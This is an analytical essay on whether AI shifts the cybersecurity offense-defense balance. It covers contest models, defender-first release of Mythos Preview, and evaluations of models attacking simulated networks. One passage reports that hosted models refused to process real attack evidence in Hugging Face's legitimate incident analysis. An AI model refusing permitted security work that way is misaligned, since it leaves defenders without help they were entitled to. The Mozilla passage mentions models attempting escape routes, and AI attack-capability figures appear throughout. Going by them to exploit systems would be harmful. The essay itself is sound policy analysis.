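The ratio form may also be unrealistic because it gives the same result whether both sides start out weak or strong, as long as the ratio between them is the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the starting level often matters a great deal. They use a broader kind of contest success function, whose output can be any measure of an attack's success, to examine what happens when both sides increase their investment by the same proportion. In several kinds of conflict, growing investment favours offense at first and defense later.

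Suppose an attacker and a defender search the same software, and each has a probability p of finding any given flaw, independently of the other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. The expected share of flaws that the attacker finds and can use is p(1 − p).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Share found only by the attacker |
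|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

When both sides are bad at searching, they rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds, and improvement at first gives it more usable flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has also found most of what the attacker finds, and further improvement leaves the attacker with fewer usable flaws. Both sides are nine times as good in the last row as in the first, and the attacker has the same number of usable flaws in both, but it has many more in the rows between.

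The p(1 − p) formula is a simplification. Garfinkel and Dafoe's own model counts "zero days", flaws that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix them don't. There are N flaws in total, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

where min means the smaller of the two numbers in brackets. The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N, and the rest is the fraction that the defender missed. If both sides make an effort of p times N, the formula becomes N × p(1 − p). With ten flaws, efforts of 1, 5 and 9 give 0.9, 2.5 and 0.9 zero days, and an effort of 10 gives none.

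The model assumes that the attacker's discoveries are unrelated to the defender's, that no new flaws appear during the period, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe tested some changes to these assumptions and found that the basic pattern held with either overlapping discoveries or diminishing returns on effort. Overlap helps the defender, and they thought AI might increase it, since two people running similar tools may find the same flaws. For this reason they called the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. In the long run, they expected defenders to win decisively if tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. That condition may be hard to meet. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises the work of Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to produce more products to defend, and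 more complex ones.

A fall in the number of zero days may also do little to protect defenders if an attacker needs only one. With ten flaws and p at 0.9, there is still a 61% chance that the attacker has found at least one that the defender has missed, the same as when p is 0.1. That chance peaks at 94% when p is 0.5 and falls to about 9% only when p reaches 0.99.

The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice somebody has to write a fix and every user has to install it. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), models this race between patching and exploitation. According to CSET's summary, if attackers could write exploits instantly and defenders could write patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on the hundredth day than without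 either technology. This is probably because attackers can use an exploit immediately, before users have installed the patch. Getting users to install patches five times as fast would reduce the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25%.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same rise and fall in ground invasions. In their main example, an attacker can strike at any of ten points on a border, can fit at most one unit of troops at each, and needs twice the defender's force at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads out evenly. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker meets 0.1 units, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 across. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get across. With four it is 0.8 again, and with five nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can no longer outnumber it by more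 than two to one. The Maginot Line is a similar real case. France did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went round it in 1940.

Four conditions are together enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop nearly any attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, there are gaps that an attacker can exploit.
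- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in one another's way. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target, the ship fires two at each incoming missile, and any missile that gets past them hits. A quarter of the missiles then get through. If the enemy fires 10, the ship takes 2.5 hits on average. If the enemy fires 100 and the ship still fires two at each, it takes 25. The interception rate is the same, but the harm is ten times as great, and the defender has no later chance to catch up.

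Applying this to AI requires asking whether a field is more like a program with a limited number of flaws or a ship under missile attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and pathogen attacks for future work. Phishing looks closer to the missile case, since stopping one message doesn't reduce how many more the criminal can send.

Their theory covers only changes in quantity, such as finding more flaws of a familiar kind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, they warn that new kinds of attack are much harder to predict. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders, even though both already existed.

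### Tabarrok's case from history

Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that history gives little reason to expect a large shift in the balance between attackers and defenders. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and criminals can now carry more of it in a pocket than IBM had produced by then. Yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. War deaths per head show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to nuclear weapons. Tabarrok concludes that the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects AI to be different.

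His tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs good security too, so a technology that makes attacking easier doesn't clearly favour anyone. This may apply to rival armies, but it applies poorly to a lone poisoner, who has little to defend.

A better explanation, from the follow-up essay *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense Defense Balance*, is that defenders adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, but the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than losing its carriers. Forecasts in which only attackers improve therefore give an upper limit on the damage. Tabarrok compares them with predictions that society would collapse when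 oil ran short, which ignored the substitutes that high prices would encourage.

This is a good objection to many alarming forecasts, but an upper limit can be very high, and adapting costs money. Tabarrok reports that American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold in total. He considers this roughly in line with the growth of the online economy. Even so, if attacks are no more successful because defenders spend far more, the attackers have still imposed a cost. The adaptation argument also assumes that an affordable countermeasure exists and that the people in danger can buy it, but a dentist, for example, has nothing like the Secret Service protection that a president gets.

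Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*. He was mainly concerned with a conflict between humanity and an AI system, but three of his points also apply to criminals using chatbots.

War deaths don't measure the balance between attack and defense, because a strong defense can make a war longer and bloodier, as it did from 1914 to 1918. O'Keefe suggested looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four strongest groups could have held 100,000 years ago.

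A temporary advantage can also be enough to cause permanent harm. Stronger neighbours have destroyed many societies, which gained nothing when those neighbours later had to defend themselves. Similarly, a single attack using AI could kill a very large number of people before anyone has built the defence.

O'Keefe also argued that the worst wars have become deadlier even if the average hasn't. On his reading of the same data, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several did in each century afterwards. One reader offered a different explanation, that wars used to be local and now involve much of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population where it was fought but hardly affected the world total. O'Keefe called this a good point, and it weakens his inference about weapons.

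Tabarrok's biological example is weaker than it looks for a different reason. Very few people have ever attempted a biological attack, so harm would stay close to zero even if each attempt had become much more likely to succeed. The small number of attempts is reassuring, but it provides almost no evidence about how a well-equipped attacker would fare. His evidence on computer crime is stronger, because criminals attempt it constantly and have had decades to exploit cheaper computing.

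### One balance or many?

Garfinkel and Dafoe say it is sometimes more appropriate to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than "the" balance, because the balance depends on the attacker's objective, the form of conflict and the people involved. The argument so far has mostly treated it as a single balance that AI might tip.

An essay from The Course Correct makes the same point with three imaginary countries. To seize half of mountainous Nationplace's land, Countryland would have to spend three times as much as Nationplace spends on defense. To seize all of it, Countryland would only have to match Nationplace's spending, because Nationplace has too few people to guard everything. Attacking exposed Stateground would cost Countryland half what Stateground must spend on defense. The balance therefore depends on the target and how much land the attacker wants, even for the same attacker with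 the same army. Countryland then builds a wall to keep its neighbours out. Stateground has secretly stockpiled a contagious germ but never used it for fear of infecting its own people, a fear the wall removes. The germ story is contrived, but it illustrates how a defense against one enemy could make another more dangerous.

AI could help a bank defend itself against hackers while making the bank's elderly customers easier to swindle over the phone, and an average of the two effects would not accurately describe either.

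The result can also depend on what counts as a successful defense. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended the same machines at the same time. Once a successful defense had to include keeping the service running, the defenders' success rate no longer differed statistically significantly from the attackers' rate of breaking in. The paper offers this as a counterpoint to claims that AI favours attackers. The counterpoint is fair for contests where both sides start together on identical targets, but it leaves out the slow patching that gives real attackers much of their advantage. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that the sides are equal.

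A shift towards offense doesn't always leave people worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. A strong defensive advantage is best for them, because they can keep the peace with small armies. A moderate offensive advantage is worst, because deterrence requires huge armies and the wars that do occur are long and destructive. A very strong offensive advantage makes war likely but short, which is less bad. The finding probably doesn't apply to crime, because a fraudster who succeeds quickly moves on to the next victim.

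Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists several competing meanings of the term, including stability, damage and difficulty, and doubts that working out which side the balance favours is worthwhile. He argues that the aim would be to help defenders either way, so the useful question is whether and how AI changes things. The first premise concerns the same question, but the direction of the change can depend on the starting point. In the flaw-finding example, moving both sides from 0.1 to 0.5 helps attackers, but moving both from 0.5 to 0.9 helps defenders. Forecasting the effect for software therefore requires knowing what share of the flaws defenders already find and how quickly users install the fixes.

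## Does it matter who gets the capability first?

In most of the calculations so far, attackers and defenders get their new tools at the same time. A developer can instead make a defender-first release, giving selected defenders a model before the public, as Anthropic did with its Mythos Preview model in Project Glasswing. This head start prevents more harm if defenders quickly use the model to improve their protection and if attackers take longer to find a substitute, such as a rival's model or stolen weights.

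### The leaders' temporary advantage

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) presented an early form of the idea in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They start from the falling cost of training. A program that could sort a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips had become cheaper and training methods needed less computation. Falling costs let more people afford any given level of performance and give everyone more performance for the same money.

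Suppose (with invented numbers) that some dangerous ability requires a model of strength 100. This year a giant company can afford a model of strength 80, a mid-sized firm 40 and a hobbyist 10, and each can afford twice as much strength every year. The company gets the ability next year, the firm in two years and the hobbyist in four, when the company's model has a strength of 1,280. Everyone eventually gets the ability, but the biggest spender gets it first and has a much stronger model by the time the others catch up. In practice the biggest spenders also keep raising their budgets. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and its GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

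Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. Governments can use this time to find out what is coming, and defenders can use the leader's better model to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, later called much the same thing an "adaptation buffer". She stresses that the preparations need not involve AI, and gives the example of plans for recovering from a large cyberattack.

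The critical period can end early or be useless. It ends immediately if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. A lead also stops mattering once extra performance has no practical value. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from having the best one. Even then, a rich developer could still run more copies than anyone else. In a field where attacking is far easier than defending, even a much better model may not help the defenders enough.

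Two papers from 2026 try to calculate how long developers should reserve a new model for defenders and how much harm that would prevent. Pilz and colleagues did not attempt either calculation.

### A race between a patch and an exploit

People who find security flaws have long given defenders a head start by telling the software's maker privately and publishing the details later, commonly after 90 days. This works if attackers don't find the flaw themselves in the meantime, and if users install the patch before anyone uses it to work out an attack. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is undermining both conditions, because attackers can now rediscover flaws with little effort and turn a patch into a working attack within hours. Keeping a flaw secret therefore gives defenders less time than it used to. A lab can still control who gets a new model,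 and when.

Their paper describes a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first. It can release its new model to everyone at once, give it to the defender now and to the attacker some weeks later, or withhold it from both. Whoever doesn't have the new model uses the previous one.

The defender and attacker then work on the same few flaws, and each can take one action a week for 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users take about nine weeks to install it, a figure based on how long software companies take to fix known flaws. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one.

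Every step except shipping can fail, but the player can try again the following week. A step with a 25% chance of success takes four weeks on average (1 divided by 0.25). When an attack happens, the defender loses 1 unit if nobody has installed the patch and half a unit if half of the users have.

The chances of success depend on the AI model, and nobody has measured them. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimate them from published test results while playing five different experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The table gives the estimates for three of the five models rated and the resulting average times for a single flaw. These times leave out the attacker's shortcut through the patch.

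| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly chance of finding the flaw | 7% | 22% | 31% |
| Weekly chance of writing an exploit | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| Weekly chance of writing a patch | 9% | 24% | 31% |
| Weekly chance of testing it successfully | 12% | 29% | 37% |
| Attacker's average time to an exploit | 39 weeks | 12 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Defender's average time to ship a patch | 35 weeks | 13 weeks | 10 weeks |

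Landolt and colleagues first gave both sides the same model and upgraded them together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. Defender welfare, which is negative because it counts damage and the defender's own work as losses, rose from -13.79 to -13.22. The defender gained only about half a unit, roughly what it loses from one attack on a half-patched flaw.

They then held the attacker a generation behind, at Opus 4.6, while the defender had Mythos Preview. Welfare improved to -9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26, probably because the defender can now ship a patch before the attacker has an exploit. In the table, the patch takes 10 weeks and the exploit takes 12. When both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker finishes about three weeks before the defender. If the new model were withheld from both, the exploit would take 12 weeks and the patch 13, so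 the attacker would still be slightly ahead.

The defender's longer list of steps, which Landolt and colleagues give as the reason for the first result, can't fully explain it. If a new model doubled every chance in the table, both sides would find, write and test in half the time, however many steps each had. Only installation wouldn't speed up, because it takes nine weeks whichever model the defender uses. The estimated chances also improved unequally. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the chance of writing an exploit rose more than sixfold, while the chance of writing a patch rose less than fourfold. With GPT-4o, the defender was ahead on average. Giving both sides the same model therefore doesn't necessarily improve them equally, and the unfavorable result for defenders comes partly from a language model's estimates that offense had gained more.

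When Landolt and colleagues varied each probability separately, the ones for testing and writing patches had the largest effects on defender welfare and the attacker's success. Faster installation also helped, because the attacker no longer benefited from using the patch as a shortcut once patches reached about 45% of users a week, compared with the 11% the researchers assumed. A company that can test and distribute its patches faster may therefore get some of the benefit of a head start without delaying anyone's access to a model.

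In the game, the lab chooses the length of the defender's head start by weighing the defender's welfare against a penalty of 0.05 units for each week it delays the public release. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws in play, the best head start is 24 weekly rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate release, it improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units and incurs a delay penalty of 1.2, a net gain of about 2.3. With only one flaw, the best head start is half as long.

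Landolt and colleagues don't present 168 days as a recommendation, and it shouldn't be read as one. No public data exist on what a week's delay costs a lab, so they picked a value from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the whole period. Their broader conclusion, that defenders should get the model first, is better supported. When they redrew the estimated chances at random 150 times for each of four model upgrades, giving defenders the model first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. But the spread of the draws came from how much the five simulated experts disagreed, and those experts were all the same program reading the same evidence, so they may well share the same mistakes.

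The game makes defence look easier than it is, because defenders can see exactly how far the attacker has got. A much more important assumption is that the attacker cannot get the new model, or anything as good, until the lab allows it.

### Whom does withholding delay?

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) drops that assumption. A spy agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal a model's weights, buy access through a middleman, train a copy on the model's answers or download a rival foreign model. The IT staff of a small hospital mostly can't do these things or aren't allowed to. If so, a restriction aimed at the criminals delays the hospital longer than it delays them.

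In Commey's model, a group searching for a substitute is equally likely to find one at any moment. If it finds substitutes at a rate of s a year, it waits 1/s years on average, and the chance that it still has nothing after t years is e^(−st). Commey then adds up the time each group has the capability, weighting a moment t years from now by e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate, so later years count for less.

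A group that finds a substitute at time T has the capability from then on, and the weights from T onwards add up to e^(−rT)/r. T is random, with a probability density of s × e^(−sT). Averaging over every possible T gives

discounted access = (1/r) × s/(s + r)

Under restriction, a group's access increases with s, the rate at which it finds substitutes, so sophisticated attackers have more access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster. In Commey's main example, r is 0.35, the attackers' rate is 0.95 (an average wait of 1.05 years) and the defenders' rate is 0.70 (1.43 years). Restriction gives the attackers 2.09 weighted years of access and the defenders 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups the maximum, 2.86.

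Release removes the attackers' advantage, but it also gives everyone, including attackers, more access. To judge a release, a regulator has to measure marginal risk separately for each kind of actor. The model adds capability only for people who wouldn't otherwise have found a substitute. Looking one year ahead, the rates above give the following results for every 100 members of each group.

| Group | Would have a substitute anyway | Gain the capability only through release |
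|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61 | 39 |
| Scattered defenders | 50 | 50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Almost none | Almost 100 |

The opportunistic attackers in the last row are a problem for supporters of open release. They would misuse a capable model if it were easy to get but won't go to any trouble for it, so they gain the most from release, while the spy agency gains the least. The argument that "the bad guys will get it anyway" may therefore be right about the agency but wrong about these attackers.

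The figures in the table also depend on the model being equally useful to everyone. If attackers substitute four times as fast as defenders (rates of 2 and 0.5) but get five times as much use out of the model, release adds slightly more to attackers' capability after a year than to defenders', 0.68 units against 0.61. Attackers may also be slower to substitute than defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups and the rates are 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers' capability as to defenders'.

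In the extreme case, a hostile state already has an equally capable model. Restricting this one would not reduce the state's abilities, so the threat from that state cannot justify the restriction. Preventing misuse by other people, or avoiding a release that nobody can reverse, may still be enough to justify it.

### How useful is a head start?

A defender-first window gives an exclusive head start only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute, and also before the public release. Let u be the rate at which the defenders finish that work, s the attackers' substitution rate and w the length of the window in years. In Commey's model the chance of success is

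u/(u + s) × (1 − e^(−(u + s)w))

The first part is the chance that the defenders would finish before the attackers if both had unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders have a rate of 0.5 per year, so they take two years on average, while attackers have a rate of 4 and take three months. A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time (0.111 × 0.989). A longer window hardly helps, since even one that never closed would succeed only 11.1% of the time. But if defenders worked as fast as attackers, the same window would succeed 50% of the time. In a case like this, money spent helping defenders test and install patches would achieve far more than another year of secrecy.

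Success in this sense is also modest, because it means that a typical chosen defender has protection in place, which doesn't help an organisation that the chosen defenders don't serve. The choice of recipients therefore matters about as much as the timing. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide for developers on giving defenders privileged access to AI with hacking abilities, suggests giving priority to those whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security contractors. It also warns that excluding defenders can leave organisations without comparable tools, while their attackers may use open models slightly behind the frontier or steal better ones.

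### Four ways to release a model

Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, users reach the model through the developer's computers or another controlled access point. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model before the developer releases the weights publicly. Under the other two, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, or with minimal restrictions.

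Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers always do. But many casual users won't bother. In Commey's main example, the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's defensive value by 13%. Whether they are worth having depends on how much casual misuse there would be without them.

Commey scores each policy by adding up its benefits, including privacy and competition, then subtracting the harm it allows and any one-off loss, such as the expected damage from never being able to recall the weights. Commey calculated the scores for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including how fast attackers find substitutes and how much opportunistic misuse there is, then repeated the calculation with narrower and wider ranges for the inputs.

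| Policy | Share of combinations it won, main ranges | Share it won, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

In the narrow ranges, controlled access won only 7.7% of the combinations and minimally restricted weights won 0.5%. So controlled access could look like a poor choice or nearly the best one, depending on how widely Commey let the inputs vary. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, not measurements, and winning 43.6% of the combinations does not mean a policy has a 43.6% chance of being right.

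How the shares change with the assumptions is more informative than their size. Controlled access won in 2.5% of the combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. It won 25.3% of the time when attackers found substitutes slowly and 12.9% when they found them quickly. The benefits of open access unrelated to security had a larger effect than the speed of substitution. As those benefits rose from the lowest quarter of their range to the highest, the share for controlled access fell from 31.5% to 6.5%. Two regulators who agreed completely about hackers could therefore still disagree about release if one cared more about privacy or competition.

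Some of the wins were also very narrow. The winner typically led by 0.227 points, but the defender-first window led by less than 0.01 points in 118 of its 642 wins.

### Why the two papers disagree

Releasing the capability to defenders first is the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws in one paper, but in less than a third of the combinations in the other. The results differ mostly because of what each paper leaves out.

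In Landolt and colleagues' game, the lab completely controls the attacker's access, so the attacker stays a generation behind throughout the window. Attackers in Commey's model may find a substitute at any time, so part of a window may protect nobody.

The lab in the game also has few serious alternatives to a head start for the defender. An embargo, which withholds the model from both sides, is almost never the best choice, because giving the model to the defender alone for the same period carries the same penalty for delay and leaves the defender better equipped. That leaves a head start or none, and a head start is better whenever one of some length gains the defender more than 0.05 units a week. Commey, by contrast, compares a defender-first window with permanent controlled access and two kinds of open release.

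The game has a single defender who gets the model on the first day and patches the software for everybody. In Commey's main example, the chosen defenders have a little under half the reach that defenders would have after an open release, because thousands of scattered programmers know systems that a small group would never look at. Commey counts those extra defenders in favor of open release, along with privacy, competition and other benefits, and counts opportunistic misuse against it. The game leaves out all of these.

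The two papers are closer than they appear from the percentages. In Commey's main example, the defender-first window ranks first, scoring -1.067 against -1.112 for open weights with safeguards. Commey's formula can also be applied to the 168-day window from the game. The chance that this window gives defenders an exclusive head start is about 58% with the main example's rates (2.5 for the chosen defenders and 0.95 for attackers) and about 10% with the pessimistic example's rates.

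Both papers are consistent with the view that a real head start is valuable. Landolt and colleagues assume defenders will have one, while Commey asks whether they will. Policymakers have to answer Commey's question first, because attackers can already download capable models.

### What a regulator would have to measure

The best-studied substitutes are open-weight models. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared them with closed models on hacking tasks. The best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. AISI described the gap as time for defenders to prepare. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the gap had broadly held.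 Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as a closed model from June on three simulated networks.

If those figures are a fair guide, the 24-week window would close at about the time open-weight substitutes arrived. But the figures measure how far models lag behind one another, not how long particular attackers have to wait, which is what matters. An attacker who steals a model doesn't need to wait for an open-weight release. An amateur may be unable to use one even when it comes. The developer of Kimi K3, an earlier version, for example, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips.

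The lag also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for the best open-weight model on hacking tests compiled by the research group Epoch AI. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months in the first part of 2026. Even within hacking, a substitute may be good enough for one job and useless for another. In tests published by NIST, the American standards agency, Kimi K3 failed to achieve the most serious kind of exploit in all 41 attempts, while the most capable hacking models succeeded in 20 out of 41 on average. A regulator who asked only whether "a comparable model" was available could wrongly conclude that a substitute existed for a particular task, or that none did.

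Commey lists six things that nobody has yet measured well enough to settle a release decision:

- How long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route, including theft.
- How long different kinds of defenders take to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them.
- How long defenders take to get from having a model to having tested protection in place.
- How many people would attack only because of a public release, and how much harm they would do.
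- How much extra protection comes from letting many more defenders take part, and whether a capability is cheaper to turn into attacks or into protection.
- How often the safeguards on hosted models block legitimate security work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own machines.

The last item delayed an investigation in July 2026. When the AI company Hugging Face tried to analyse an intrusion into its systems, commercial hosted models refused to process the evidence, which contained real attack commands. Its staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines.

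Some of these quantities will be hard to measure. Criminals don't report when they obtain a model, and nobody can directly count the attacks that a restriction prevented. How long defenders take is much easier to measure, because the developer chooses who gets early access and can make reporting a condition. Commey suggests tying the length of an early-access window to milestones such as tested patches and the number of systems protected. A developer that asked defenders for those figures would know within months whether they were using their head start.

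## What has happened in cybersecurity?

Project Glasswing has run long enough to show what defenders do with a head start. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026. The project gave partners in industry and open-source software access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in critical programs (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Cybersecurity also has unusually good public records. A newly disclosed software flaw normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and several organisations list flaws once they have evidence that attackers have used them.

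The records leave little doubt that AI finds flaws faster than people fix them. They are much weaker evidence about whether break-ins have become more likely or more costly, and the premise that AI adds harm on balance depends on that.

### From a flaw to a fix

A flaw stops being useful to attackers only after people have found it, confirmed it, told the software's maintainers, written and tested a patch, published it, and installed it on the machines that run the software. An open-source program, whose code anyone can read and reuse, may have a few volunteer maintainers and run on machines that belong to millions of people they don't know.

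AI speeds up the early steps most. Models can search code that people stopped checking years ago, and they have become better at telling real flaws from false alarms. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes early experiments with models such as GPT-4, which raised too many false alarms to be practical. Newer systems write and run a small test for each suspected flaw, and discard those they can't reproduce. Models can also help write patches, though people still have to review them. AI helps least with installing patches, because the timing depends on when each organisation can interrupt its work.

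An attacker needs only a flaw, an exploit for it and one unpatched machine. AI helps attackers find flaws and write exploits, and defenders' delays in patching give them more time to do both.

Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), which summarises an annual study of data breaches, reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the breaches, more than by any other route. The slowdown in patching probably began before Mythos Preview existed, and therefore before Glasswing's partners received it.

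Anthropic is shortening the time it keeps software flaws secret because it now sees other people find the same flaws more often. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual 90 days before publication to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws Anthropic reports in January 2027. Flaws that attackers are already using keep their seven-day limit, and software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems, can get more time.

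The company will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch appears instead of 45. If Verizon's median applies to these flaws, fewer than half of the affected organisations will have installed the patch after 30 days, compared with slightly more than half after 45. The extra 15 days of secrecy may not have protected the slower organisations much, though, since attackers can work out the flaw from the patch itself.

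### How large was the jump?

According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In the most useful outside test, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

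AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

However, the network had no active security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore reasonably concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but declined to say how it would do against a well-defended one.

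Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The partners' version of Mythos Preview had also finished a second AISI network, a simulation built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had failed that simulation in AISI's original test.

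Epoch AI's index mostly measures how well models write exploits, and only one of its benchmarks focuses explicitly on defense. So the seven-month figure is a good measure of how much attackers would gain, but a poor measure for defenders.

Epoch AI was less sure that there had been a jump in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a bigger search finds more flaws even with the same tools. One startup claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is presumably easier when someone has already found it. Mythos Preview found only one flaw, of low severity, in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly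 already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI thought the model's real advantages were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at distinguishing serious flaws from minor ones.

### What Mozilla did with it

Mozilla's Firefox 150 browser release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Including flaws from other sources, it fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, at least 14 times its typical monthly total of 20 to 30 in 2025. One of the flaws Mozilla has described had been in the browser for 15 years and another for 20.

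Mozilla's existing system and the work of its staff contributed to this result along with the model. Mozilla had already built the system around an earlier model, Opus 4.6. The system ran many searches at once, removed duplicates, and passed the results into Mozilla's normal process for tracking and fixing flaws. When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla used it in place of Opus 4.6. More than 100 people then contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla reported long days over several months.

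A flaw with a high rating may not be enough to let an attacker take over someone's computer, because Firefox keeps its parts separate and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla also generally doesn't check whether each flaw would work in a real attack. Mozilla's logs contained many attempts by the models to escape through a route that its engineers had already closed, after years of reports, by redesigning part of the browser. The redesign stopped a whole class of attack, including attempts by a model developed later.

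Firefox is the best evidence so far for the optimistic part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory, in which defenders win once they find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Mozilla doesn't claim to have reached that point, but it plans to have models scan each incoming code change, which is roughly what getting there would require. Most software projects, however, have neither Mozilla's paid security team nor its years of investment in automated testing.

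### Reports without fixes

Anthropic reports many flaws directly to open-source projects and keeps a public count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
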